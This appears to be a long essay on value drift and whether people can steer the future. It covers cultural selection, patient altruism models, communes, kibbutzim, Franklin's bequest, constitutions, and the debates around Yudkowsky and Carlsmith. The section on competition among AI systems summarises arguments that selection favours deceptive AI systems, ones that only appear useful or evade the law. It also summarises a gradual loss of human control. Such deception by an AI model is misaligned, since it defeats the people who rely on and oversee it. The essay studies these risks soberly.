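Hanson has since come to worry that selection among cultures is too weak. *Our Big Oops* compares cultural evolution to driving, where a car stays on the road only if the driver can steer quickly enough for its speed. Three hundred years ago, he says, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly. War, famine or disease soon destroyed any culture that adopted harmful norms, and its neighbours took over. Now a single elite culture dominates the world, activists change its norms quickly, and cultures rarely die. Hanson concludes that norms are drifting away from whatever keeps a society going. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that he sees falling birth rates as a sign that the world's main culture is becoming "less adaptive".

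The World Values Survey data that Hanson discussed count against part of this, since national values mostly grew further apart. He could reply that he means the culture of elites, which may have converged while the wider public's did not. But his list of possible symptoms also includes more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war. If weaker competition has allowed these changes, it has helped people realise some of their ideals.

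Hanson would answer that maladaptive lineages disappear, and their ideals with them. He projects that insular religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every twenty years, could dominate the world in a few centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish today, and 14 doublings would take them to 6.5 billion in 280 years. That assumes they would still have large families and keep most of their children in the faith once they no longer lived among outsiders who buy their furniture and defend their borders. Hanson expects that such groups, once dominant, would grow rich and peaceful and start to drift too.

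His possible remedies are unattractive. Splitting the world into many isolated cultures would restore variety but slow innovation. Bringing back poverty, war and disease would restore selection, but he admits it would do severe harm. Anyone who values freedom from hunger for its own sake has a strong reason to reject the second remedy, even if they accept everything he says about drift.

### Competition among AI systems

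*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to artificial intelligence. Developers make many different AI systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy the most successful, so selection applies to AI systems too. Hendrycks argues that it will favour selfish ones. For example, an AI agent that runs a business with instructions not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, so it will tend to earn more and attract more customers.

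Hendrycks counts anything as selfish if it spreads itself at the expense of others, as a cuckoo does, whether or not it intends to. By this standard, an AI system that takes someone's job is often selfish. This makes the conclusion easier to defend but less alarming, because almost any popular labour-saving product could count as selfish. Hendrycks's claim that selection will favour deception is more worrying. He notes that a system can spread by only appearing useful, much as an orchid without nectar can still attract bees.

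Developers can choose which systems to copy, so their position is more like Muir's when he bred hens that could live together peacefully. They could test for honesty and reject any system that fails. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent natural selection among these systems, but he thinks competition between companies and between armies will weaken safety measures. Muir didn't face this pressure, because he had no rival who would have sold more eggs by breeding aggressive hens.

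Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. They think economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want because these systems depend on them. Someone can buy coffee because strangers want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to disappear with them.

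If AI systems do the work, fight the wars and spread the ideas, these constraints weaken. A state that taxes AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that keep people in charge may lose to companies that don't, and the winners can spend their profits lobbying for rules that help them further. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst case, AI firms outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford food.

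This is a version of the bees and orchids problem on the scale of a whole society. Profit correlates with meeting human needs because most customers and workers are human, so the correlation may not hold if that changes. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present institutions tend to satisfy human preferences, not that these institutions are just.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the people in this account hardly fight back. The account's feedback loops all make the problem worse, whereas new technologies have usually provoked opposition that changed how people used them. The abolition of slavery supports this, since campaigners defeated an industry that was still profitable. But many of the ways in which people have resisted governments and employers, such as strikes and refusing to enlist, work because those governments and employers need them.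 Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed before AI systems have replaced most workers than afterwards. Jedlička also argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives, and that this upheaval could change or reverse the technology's course, which makes early resistance more plausible.

### Christiano's argument for patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that selection does not favour selfishness at all once agents can plan far enough ahead. Assadi traces the idea to a 2012 post by Carl Shulman.

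1. Anyone who cares about the far future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever she wants to do with them later.
2. So selection among agents who plan well does not favour selfish ones over altruistic ones.
3. It does favour patient ones, because they save and invest more, and use their influence to shape the next generation.
4. So preferences about the long run will come to dominate, and preferences about one's own near future will lose most of their influence.
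5. When people reflect on what they want for the long run, their preferences are fairly altruistic and not too different from one another.
6. So the future will probably be much more altruistic than the present.

Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the altruist started by making people happy while her rival took over one galaxy after another, she would soon have no resources left. So she would expand as fast as he did, or join others in stopping him, and make people happy later.

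Under Hamilton's rule, genes for helping strangers tend to die out, so Christiano has to explain why the future would be different. He answers that animals act on short-sighted drives rather than working backwards from distant goals, and selection keeps the drives that happen to lead to more offspring. Humans plan somewhat better, but they can't reliably copy their values into their children. Machine intelligences might be able to plan well and also copy their values reliably into their successors.

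Hanson and Christiano agree that successful agents will gather resources and spread, but they disagree about why. Hanson expects selection to favour those who want descendants for their own sake, because a simple goal is easier to pursue in changing conditions. But an altruist intelligent enough to see that she needs to expand will make the same choices, so selection won't favour either over the other. The case for Hanson's prediction is strongest if agents are only moderately good at planning, because an altruist who has to work out each time whether expansion still serves her ideals will sometimes get it wrong.

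The fifth step concerns bargaining between people's values rather than selection. Christiano expected a successful bargain between everyone's long-run values to be perhaps ten times worse than a future shaped by his own, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted basing this partly on what academics and intellectuals want, and they may not be typical.

Christiano also thought that people who deliberately try to do good will create most of the future's value, even if they control only 1% of its resources. For that to be true, each unit of resources would have to do more than 99 times as much good in their hands as in anyone else's. He thought the difference might be this large because self-interested people have little reason to create as many happy people as they could, or to make sure that later generations can enjoy their lives. These reasons are strongest on a linear view, where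 a larger happy population is always better, but someone whose ideal is a world without famine could get most of what she wants from farmers who are trying to earn a living.

### How faithfully values pass to the next generation

Patience could greatly increase a group's share of wealth over the long run. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, but the patient group saves more, so its wealth grows by 2% a year while the other group's grows by 1%. After 1,000 years, the patient group would be (1.02/1.01)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 19,000, times as rich as the other.

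Now suppose that a new generation inherits every 25 years, and that a share d of the patient group's heirs join the other group and take their wealth with them. If P is the patient group's wealth and Q is the other group's, then one generation later

P′ = (1 − d) × 1.02²⁵ × P

Q′ = 1.01²⁵ × Q + d × 1.02²⁵ × P

Over 25 years, 2% growth multiplies wealth by about 1.64 and 1% growth multiplies it by about 1.28. The patient group can keep up only if (1 − d) × 1.64 is more than 1.28, so d must be below about 22%. Its share of all wealth then settles at about 1 − d/0.218.

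| Heirs who leave in each generation | Patient group's long-run share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 22% or more | 0% |

If nine out of ten heirs stay, the patient group ends up with only a little over half of all wealth, although its growth rate would otherwise have made it 19,000 times richer. The threshold also depends on how much faster patience makes wealth grow. If the patient group's wealth grew at 1.1% instead of 2%, its share would tend to zero once more than about 2.4% of its heirs left each generation.

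Recruits from the other group can offset some of the losses. If a quarter of each group's heirs switch sides, the patient group loses more than 22% each generation but still ends up with about 56% of the wealth. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if patient values are either easy to inherit or attractive to other people's children. He accepted that this is hard for existing institutions. A foundation, for instance, has to hire staff from the general population, and their values gradually replace its founder's.

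Longer lives would help more. If the groups' wealth changed hands only once a century and 10% of the patient heirs left each time, the patient share would settle near 84%. Assadi suggests that advanced AI could preserve values even more faithfully, because AI systems needn't age or die, can correct errors in their stored data, and might return to an earlier version if their goals drifted. But faithful copying helps whichever patient values are around when it becomes possible, including a tyrant's as well as a philanthropist's.

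### Crawford's objections

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Crawford (2024) reduces Christiano's argument to three premises and doubts all of them: that people who care most about the far future will have the most influence over it, that their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's, and that the future will be good if such people are in charge.

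Against the premise about values, he points out that Nazis and religious fanatics can also care intensely about the far future. His model uses the replicator equation,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

where xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which its values spread, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. A group grows if its values spread faster than average. Suppose that 1% of people share Christiano's values, and that these spread at a rate of 1.5 while everyone else's spread at 1. If time is measured in years, they make up 10% of the population within 5 years and 60% within 10. Now add fanatics, who start at 0.2% but spread at 1.8. The group with Christiano's values peaks at just over 20% after about 8 years and then declines, and by that time the fanatics are already half the population.

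Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread so fast forever. In another version of the model, fanatical groups take turns growing quickly while the rest shrink, and the people with Christiano's values win because they grow steadily. So the result depends on growth rates that nobody can estimate far in advance. Fanatics could also have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because they are more willing to seize power by force. But people who reason carefully and compromise may be better at getting what they want. Nazism offers some support for both points, since it spread very fast and then lost a war to a broad coalition.

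Crawford also disputes the premise about influence. People who care about the far future and share Christiano's values know how little they understand the effects of their actions, so they may hesitate to do anything drastic. Someone who cares only about the next few years has less reason to hesitate. Crawford's example is Donald Trump, whose decision to take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement could have had effects long after his presidency.

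This shows that short-sighted people can have lasting effects, but Christiano can accept that. He claims that patient people gradually accumulate more control, and a cautious investor can do that as well as a bold one. The objection is more serious if somebody can make a permanent change before patient people have gained much control. In the model with equal starting wealth and no defections, the patient group needs about 234 years to become ten times as rich as the other. If a ruler locked in her own values after 50 years, the patient group would be only about 1.6 times as rich by then.

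The last premise depends on people with good values succeeding in making the future good. But they might build an AI system that doesn't share their values, or one that faithfully follows values they would have rejected after more thought. Crawford adds that even if they avoided these mistakes, a conflict with aliens could ruin the result. He concludes only that we have no principled way to say how likely the future is to be good, not that it will be bad.

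### When the patient can stop competing

Saving is only a means for Christiano's altruist, so she must eventually spend. If her rivals are still competing, she loses influence by spending. Suppose she spends just enough each year to reduce the growth of her wealth from 2% to 1.9%, while an equally rich rival spends nothing. After 1,000 years she has about 38% as much wealth as the rival, and after 10,000 years about one 18,000th. While she waits to spend, she behaves much like someone who wants wealth for its own sake, and helps a child with cancer only when doing so also increases her wealth.

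How long she must wait depends on what could end the competition. Assadi identifies three possibilities: a world government, strong coordination between rival powers, and technology that makes defence much easier than attack. Such technology would let a group live by its ideals without persuading anyone else to share them. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers couldn't reach them. The expansion of the universe will also cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but this will take tens of billions of years.

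If competition decides the future unless at least one of these conditions holds, then

P(evolutionary future) = P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who puts each at 50% should give an evolutionary future a 12.5% chance, setting aside the possibility that humanity dies out first. Assadi treats the product as a lower bound, because competition might also continue under a weak world government or after coordination breaks down. But it isn't a lower bound on the chance of a bad future. If Christiano is right about patience, some of the futures that nobody chose will belong to people who were waiting for a chance to do good.

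## What happens to projects founded to serve an ideal?

Christiano's patient altruists would have to keep the same aim for generations while their surroundings rewarded other things. People have tried this on a smaller scale, through communes, charitable trusts and constitutions. Many of these projects soon failed, and others lasted by turning into something their founders hadn't planned.

### What communes ask of their members

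A commune that shares its food equally will attract some people who want the food but not the work. It can keep them out by making membership unpleasant for anyone who doesn't believe in its purpose. Suppose living in the commune is worth 10 to anybody, but its bans on alcohol, jewellery and sex reduce that value by 12 for a free rider and by only 4 for a believer, who thinks God wants her to obey them. Joining would leave the believer 6 better off and the free rider 2 worse off, so only the believer joins.

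This is the main idea of the costly signalling theory of religion. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested the theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, using records of what each demanded of its members and how long it lasted. The 30 religious communes imposed, on average, more than twice as many costly requirements as the 53 secular ones. Stricter religious communes also tended to last longer, but strictness made no clear difference to how long secular ones lasted. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) compared 11 secular groups, including four American student fraternities that demand a lot of their members, and found no sign that the demands explained how much members trusted each other.

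The difference may be that members of a secular group can argue about whether a rule is worth keeping. If a secular commune bans coffee to save money, a member can work out that the ban saves very little, but nobody can check a religious commune's claim that God disapproves of coffee.

Religious communes lasted longer than secular ones in the nineteenth century. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites an earlier study of 143 communes, in which 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. If the risk of failure was the same every year, about 4.5% of religious communes and 16% of secular ones failed annually.

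It is less clear that strictness made communes last. A commune that survives for decades has more time to make rules and leave records of them, so strictness may partly be a result of lasting. Studying only famous survivors would be more misleading. Suppose 1,000 communes each have a 10% chance of failing every year, whatever their members believe or do. About five will still exist after 50 years, and a visitor to those five will probably find some shared habit and conclude that it saved them. Sosis and Bressler reduced this problem by including communes that failed quickly, though one that broke up within weeks probably left no list of its rules.

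Bader and colleagues doubt that religion itself matters. They followed 454 American communes from 1995 to 2000 and found that 86% of the religious ones survived, compared with 78% of the others. When they adjusted for other differences, using the 233 communes with complete data, the effect of religion was no longer statistically significant. A commune that owned all its land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving, each doubling in size raised the odds by nearly 40%, and older communes did better than younger ones.

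Religion may still help communes survive. The analysis's best estimate is that it raises the odds of survival by almost half, though the data are too few to rule out chance. Adjusting for age may also hide part of the benefit, because if religion helps communes last, religious communes will tend to be older.

Bader and colleagues also warn against treating survival as success, and the Shakers illustrate why. They were Christian pacifists who gave women and men equal authority and required celibacy. The rule probably kept out anyone who wasn't serious, but it also meant they had no children and depended on converts and orphans. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful now. The Oneida Community, which John Humphrey Noyes founded in New York in 1848, abolished private property and exclusive marriage so that its members could live without sin. Its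 members did have children, but many of the children went to college and came back without Noyes's faith. In 1881 the members turned the commune into a joint-stock company, which made silverware for more than a century.

Oneida and the Shakers both had difficulty passing on their values. In the model of patient wealth, a group loses its lead if too many heirs defect, and Oneida shows how easily that can happen. The Shakers had no heirs, so they had to find outsiders who already wanted to live as they did.

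### Equal pay in the kibbutz

The Israeli kibbutzim did not rely on religion to enforce their rules, and most shared equally for far longer than a typical secular commune lasted. The first opened in 1910, and settlers founded most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s (Abramitzky, 2011, *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off*). The founders wanted to create a "new human being" who cared more about the group than about himself. Members received equal shares of the income, owned no private property and ate in communal dining halls.

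Economists would expect equal sharing on a kibbutz to fail. As Abramitzky explains, the most able members have a reason to leave because they can earn more elsewhere, less able people have a reason to join, and nobody gains much by working harder. In practice, members lived and ate together, so they noticed who was shirking. Leaving was also expensive, because the kibbutz owned the houses and the savings.

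A small example with invented numbers shows why the cost of leaving matters so much. Suppose five members could earn 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 a year outside, and produce the same amounts inside. If they all stay, each gets 100. Let W be what a member would give up each year by leaving, such as her home and her share of the kibbutz's services. She leaves if

outside wage > equal share + W

If W is 45, everyone stays, because even the best earner would give up 145 to get 140. If W is 15, the members who could earn 120 and 140 leave. The equal share then falls to 80, so the member who could earn 100 leaves too. The two people who remain each get a share of 70.

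The wealth of many kibbutzim fell sharply in the 1980s. They had borrowed heavily while inflation was high, and when the government brought inflation down in 1985, many couldn't pay their debts. Some were hit much harder than others, and *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008) compares them. It finds that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, and that a kibbutz's wealth gave them a reason to stay. Richer kibbutzim also kept more of their equality. The comparison isn't perfect, since a kibbutz that borrowed recklessly may have had other problems that drove people away. But the findings fit the later move away from equal pay. Kibbutzim began to pay members according to their jobs in the late 1990s, and by about 2010 roughly three-quarters had done so, usually with a safety net for the poorest.

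The founders would have been disappointed, but the poorest members may have been better off than if nothing had changed. In the example, suppose W is 15 and each member now keeps 65% of what she produces, while the five share the rest equally. The best earner gets 126, which is enough to keep her, because she would lose a further 15 by leaving. The poorest gets 74. She got 100 when everyone stayed and shared equally, but that is no longer possible, and equal sharing would now give her only 70. In 2014 Abramitzky and Victor Lavy reported that teenagers did better at school in kibbutzim that had changed how they paid members early, presumably because education had begun to affect what they could earn.

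Equality inside the kibbutz also depended on keeping some people out. The Forward's *Why The Idea Of An Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always A Myth*, a review of Abramitzky's later book, objects that kibbutzim turned away unskilled people and Jews of non-European descent. Abramitzky asks whether refusing weaker applicants is consistent with equality and mutual aid. Selective admission meant that the most productive members gave up less income by sharing, but it excluded the people who would have gained most from sharing. Many kibbutzim also hired outsiders to work in their fields and factories, although the movement had rejected hired labour as exploitation.

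It is hard to say how much of this equality came from the ideal, because equal sharing is also a form of insurance. A young settler in the 1930s didn't know whether she would be healthy or good at anything useful, so she had a selfish reason to accept it. By forty she knew, and if she was healthy and skilled, she no longer had that reason. An ideal that is in members' interest at the start may later stop being in the interest of those the project most needs to keep.

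### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in a 1789 codicil to his will. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts described the terms in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960). Each city was to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship there and wanted to set up in business. Each loan was to be between £15 and £60 and guaranteed by two respectable citizens. Franklin hoped that there would always be "virtuous and benevolent Citizens" willing to manage the fund without pay.

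He calculated that each fund of £1,000, growing at 5% a year, would be worth £131,000 after a hundred years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. That remainder would grow to about £4 million, of which roughly a quarter would go to the city and the rest to the state.

The lending soon dwindled in Boston. At first, nearly the whole fund was on loan to craftsmen, but from 1827 most of the money was with an insurance company. The share on loan was less than 6% by 1836 and less than 1% by 1866, and the managers made no loans after 1886. The court blamed the difficulty of finding guarantors, changes in the economy and the decline of apprenticeship.

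Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts more of the blame on the managers, saying that those in both cities undervalued Franklin's plan to help individuals become independent. Almost all the lending had stopped fifty years before the last apprentice borrowed, so changing times can't be the whole explanation. The managers were unpaid, and depositing the money was much less work than judging whether a 24-year-old cooper would repay his loan. They could also point to the growing balance as proof that they were looking after the fund. The young craftsmen who might have borrowed had no easy way to complain.

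The fund grew, but less than Franklin had hoped. Boston received $4,444 in 1791 and had about $431,000 at the start of 1894, a growth rate of about 4.5% a year. It then paid out $329,000, and the remainder grew at about 4% a year to $4.65 million in 1991. At 5%, the remainder would have grown to nearly $12 million. Yenawine puts the combined value of both cities' funds in 1991 at $6.5 million, compared with a forecast of $36 million.

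Even spending the first payment was difficult. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* describes how Franklin's heirs delayed it with a lawsuit, and how the city then argued about who the managers were. Franklin had named the town's selectmen and three ministers, but Boston had replaced its selectmen when it became a city in 1822. A court ruled in 1903 that the aldermen had not inherited the job. The money, which Andrew Carnegie matched, paid for a technical school that opened in 1908, 17 years after Franklin's first century had ended.

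In 1958 the state legislature agreed to end the trust early and give everything to the school. The foundation that ran the school argued that Franklin had wanted to help young craftsmen, and that the loans had become impossible. The court refused to allow this in 1960, because it thought he had also wanted to make a gift to later generations, who could still receive it. The school tried again when the two hundred years were up. In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts ruled that the city and state should decide what to do with the money. By then, according to Nealon (1993) in the Boston Globe, the fund had been making loans to medical students. The legislature eventually chose to give the money to the school.

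Philadelphia put its share of Benjamin Franklin's bequest, about $520,000, towards vocational education for high-school students, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Franklin fund to go to city students* (1990). Pennsylvania divided its $1.7 million between a science museum and a group of community foundations, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ben Franklin’s Bequest Helps Students Pay for College*.

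Franklin's money did a lot for education but, for most of the two centuries, very little for young people starting a business. Compound interest was the part of his plan that survived best, because it only required people to leave the money alone. But a technical school is a reasonable successor to an apprenticeship, and Franklin had left the final payments to the judgement of people who would know what their cities needed. He admitted in the codicil that it was perhaps a "vain Fancy" to expect the scheme to run without interruption.

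### Who may change the rules?

Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant who died in 1831, left much less to later judgement. His will founded a boarding school for poor orphans but restricted it to white boys. Removing the restrictions took lawsuits and civil-rights protests from the 1950s onwards, and the school admitted its first Black student in 1968 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The change was value drift by the definition used here, since Girard would not have endorsed it, but it was plainly an improvement because it brought the school closer to the ideal of caring for orphans.

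Courts in English-speaking countries can change a charity's purpose under a doctrine called *cy pres*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Traditionally, they do so only if the original purpose has become impossible, impractical or illegal. This protects donors from trustees who merely think of a better use for the money. Beryl Buck, for example, left oil shares worth about $10 million to help people in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. After Shell bought the oil company in 1979, the bequest was worth more than $250 million, and the foundation managing it asked a court for permission to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. The court refused in 1986 because there was still plenty the money could do in Marin. People elsewhere in the Bay Area needed it more, but if courts granted such requests freely, donors would have less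 reason to trust foundations with their money.

The people who ask to change a founder's terms often want the money themselves. The foundation that ran the technical school in Boston had a sincere case for ending Franklin's trust early, but it also stood to gain the whole fund. In 1977 some legislators proposed giving the fund to Boston University, and the court advised that this would be unconstitutional. People can therefore use a power to amend either to correct a founder's mistakes or to take over what she built.

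In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that national constitutions written since 1789 typically last about 19 years. They found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are fairly easy to amend, detailed, and written with input from many groups. A country that can amend its constitution has less reason to replace it. Some of the causation may run the other way, since it is easier to bring rival groups together to write a constitution in a country that is already peaceful. But since 1789 the United States has kept a short constitution that is very hard to amend, though its judges have changed what many of the clauses mean in practice.

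A constitution, like a commune, can last without serving its stated ideals. Stalin's constitution of 1936 promised Soviet citizens freedom of speech and of the press, and it stayed in force for 41 years, more than twice the typical lifespan of a constitution. The American founders wrote that they wanted to "establish Justice", but they barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and made that clause unamendable until then. Americans abolished slavery by amendment in 1865, after a civil war that had killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

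## Should people steer the future toward their ideals, and whose?

In 1967 the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. The disease had not died out naturally in thousands of years, so people removed it. A success like this can make it easy to overlook the assumptions behind the view that if an ideal won't come about by itself, people should bring it about. That view assumes that steering can succeed, that the steerers' ideals are good enough, and that trying doesn't make things worse.

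A project can pursue a bad ideal, fail to achieve its aim, or do unintended harm, and any one of these can happen without the others. Franklin's plan to lend money to young craftsmen was kind and harmless, but the lending soon dwindled. The American states that passed eugenics laws sterilised the people they meant to, but their ideal was bad. In 1958 the Chinese government told people to kill sparrows because sparrows eat grain. People killed enormous numbers of them, and the insects that the sparrows had also been eating multiplied and damaged the crops. This contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, though the famine had mostly other causes. Smallpox was an unusually easy case, because almost everyone wanted to be rid of it and the vaccine had few other effects.

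### The case for steering

Yudkowsky once felt, without putting it into words, that everything would be all right in the end. He invented the thought experiment in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) to cure himself of this feeling. It starts with a God who doesn't grant every prayer but steps in when things get bad enough, as loving parents might let a toddler burn a finger but not let a car run her over. If somebody tortured conscious people in a computer simulation, this God would stop it.

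Yudkowsky then asks what *would* happen in a simulation, given certain rules and a certain starting point. His example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. A cell with three living neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with two stays as it was, and any other cell is dead. A large enough grid can carry out any computation, so in principle it could contain thinking beings. The rules' implications are mathematical facts that not even God can change. If they imply that a conqueror tortures innocent people to death and lives happily to old age, that would happen, because the rules contain no exception for innocent people. Yudkowsky thinks we live in a universe of this kind.

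He suspects that many atheists still reason as if some outcomes were not allowed. They may believe that someone else would have started the Second World War if Hitler had become an architect, or that technology can't do more harm than good. He had assumed that humanity couldn't go extinct. Since nothing enforces such limits, he concludes that people have to build their own. They can't change the laws of physics, but they can put up "guardrails" that make the part of the future they can affect fairer than it would otherwise be. As in James's meliorism, nothing guarantees that they will succeed.

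The thought experiment shows that catastrophes are possible, but not how likely they are. It also gives a reason not to steer the future carelessly, because no law of nature prevents a well-meant plan from ending in disaster. Someone who takes the argument seriously should worry about her own project as much as about what will happen without it.

In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an outlook he calls *deep atheism*, with Yudkowsky as its model. Deep atheists deny that a good God made the world, as ordinary atheists do, but they also distrust the things people may rely on instead, such as nature and intelligence. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of their reasoning, a good world is like a sandcastle, one particular arrangement among a vast number, so shaking a box of sand will hardly ever produce one. Intelligence doesn't solve the problem, because it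 serves whatever goals its owner already has. In a lecture, Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program, which won't start helping the meek however good it gets at chess. Deep atheists don't trust competition either, because it rewards power. They conclude that a good future needs somebody with good values to steer towards it.

The strength of this argument depends on the ideal. Carlsmith notes that if the good is simply the absence of suffering, undirected processes can achieve it, as they did on Earth before there were any animals. Universal kindness is less likely to arise by chance because it requires beings who are kind. He also denies that the mere possibility of danger justifies constant vigilance, which is tiring and takes resources. A patient should check her doctor's prescriptions only if mistakes are reasonably likely and she would be able to spot them.

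Carlsmith still accepts much of deep atheism. In the last essay of his series, he argues that people who see nature as sacred can find it hard to say that cancer is simply bad. A deep atheist can easily say so and set about curing it.

Whether people can steer the future toward their ideals depends partly on the kind of universe they live in. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, observes that people seldom decide how far to trust the universe by weighing evidence. After his wife died of cancer, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis asked whether God might be evil, though her death can't have taught him much about how common cancer is. Nielsen's own view, *optimistic cosmism*, is that the universe looks indifferent but is surprisingly easy to improve in places. We can imagine universes that none of their inhabitants could understand or control, but in this one, creatures as small as humans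 can discover natural laws and use them to make "friendly local enclaves", with courts and hospitals. Several billion people can now expect to learn to read and to live past 70.

Huxley's garden and a city without smallpox are enclaves of this sort, and they show that people can succeed on a small scale, at least for a while. But as Nielsen notes, only a fairly friendly universe could contain anyone to judge it. He is also troubled by Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which says roughly that civilisations tend to invent something that destroys them. If that is true, the knowledge that lets people build an enclave will eventually let them wreck it. One response would be to give somebody enough power to stop any dangerous invention, but then it would matter a great deal who held that power.

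### Whom can a steerer trust?

Yudkowsky distrusts nature and intelligence but trusts human values, at least compared with the alternatives. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why that distrust shouldn't extend to human values too. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, so a small mistake in someone's goals can ruin the future if she pursues them hard enough. But people's goals also differ from one another. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with a future in which everyone has perfect experiences inside a machine, which Yudkowsky counts as a disaster. Even two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters might have slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each might then fill the universe with something the other considers nearly worthless.

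The same reasoning applies to a person's later self. Someone who reads a book or falls in love may care about slightly different things afterwards. If slight differences in values are fatal, she should try to keep power from her future self. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that the only safe ruler of the universe is her present self. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either, but he argues that the premises lead to it unless something else rules it out.

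People might have no reason to fight over whose ideals steer the future if they would all come to share the same values after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. He puts more weight on the fact that the argument for conflict imagines somebody becoming dictator of the universe, which would be frightening whoever it was. People with different values live together now because none of them has that much power. The law and other people's power limit what a neighbour can do, so nobody needs to know what he would do with a galaxy. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that if sharing the world with people who have different values were bad for us in itself, we ought to regret every birth.

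Carlsmith's other reason is moral. *Being nicer than Clippy*, named after an imaginary AI system that turns everything into paperclips, describes a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips. Liberal societies leave such people alone, as they do stamp collectors. Carlsmith supposes that the sect grows rich honestly and will eventually use most of the galaxies for paperclips, while everyone else keeps a generous share. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But while it may be fair to compete with the sect for unclaimed galaxies, he argues that attacking it would make its opponents the aggressors, even if their ideals were better.

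Dividing power among people works well for those who can defend themselves or vote. Carlsmith admits that goodness needs some power of its own, and that respect for people's property doesn't extend to letting them torture anyone on it. But someone has to decide what counts as torture, and for most of history the law has treated a farmer's hens as the farmer's business. Dividing power helps hens only if some people use their share on the hens' behalf.

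### Fixing the values of descendants

People who don't exist yet can't defend themselves against attempts to shape their values. According to Carlsmith, Robin Hanson argues that human values have changed enormously over time, mostly for reasons unrelated to rational reflection, and will keep changing. He concludes that anyone who fears AI systems because of their strange values should be just as afraid of their own descendants. Hanson considers it intolerant to try to control either, and asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them.

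Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad not to have been replaced by someone with different values. If we created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they had failed to impose their values on later generations. Aristotle thought some people were natural slaves. If a good argument could have changed his mind, forcing that belief on later generations would have been a mistake by his own standards.

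That reply assumes that values changed at least partly for good reasons, which Hanson denies. But if he is right, it's hard to see why we should leave the future alone. Our descendants' values would horrify us even after we fully understood them, and we would have every reason to want something else. Carlsmith accepts this and still feels something is wrong with controlling them.

In another essay, Carlsmith looks for the source of this feeling in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis imagines the first generation to learn how to shape human nature at will. A few hundred "conditioners" would decide what everyone after them wanted, so humanity's conquest of nature would be one generation's conquest of all the others. Lewis compares traditional teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds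 know nothing about.

In his lecture, Carlsmith draws attention to the difference between brainwashing children and giving them honest arguments while letting them disagree. Lewis thought that only belief in an objective morality, binding on teachers and pupils alike, could keep teaching from becoming tyranny. But people of any metaethical view can respect this difference, and a moral realist can still brainwash children. People who respect it can still have a good deal of influence on the future, since parents who explain why cruelty is wrong are also trying to shape their children's values.

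Lock-in goes much further, because it removes later generations' power to change their minds. It appeals to people who have watched an ideal gradually change. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity, and few people object. But in March 1861 the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have stopped Congress from ever abolishing slavery in the states that had it. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it pointless.

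Locking in values protects bad ones as well as good ones, so it depends more than any other policy on the steerers' ideals being good enough. Locking in a few prohibitions is probably safer in general than locking in a complete vision of society, because it leaves more for later generations to decide. But even a single prohibition can protect bad values, as the amendment proposed in 1861 to protect slavery would have done.

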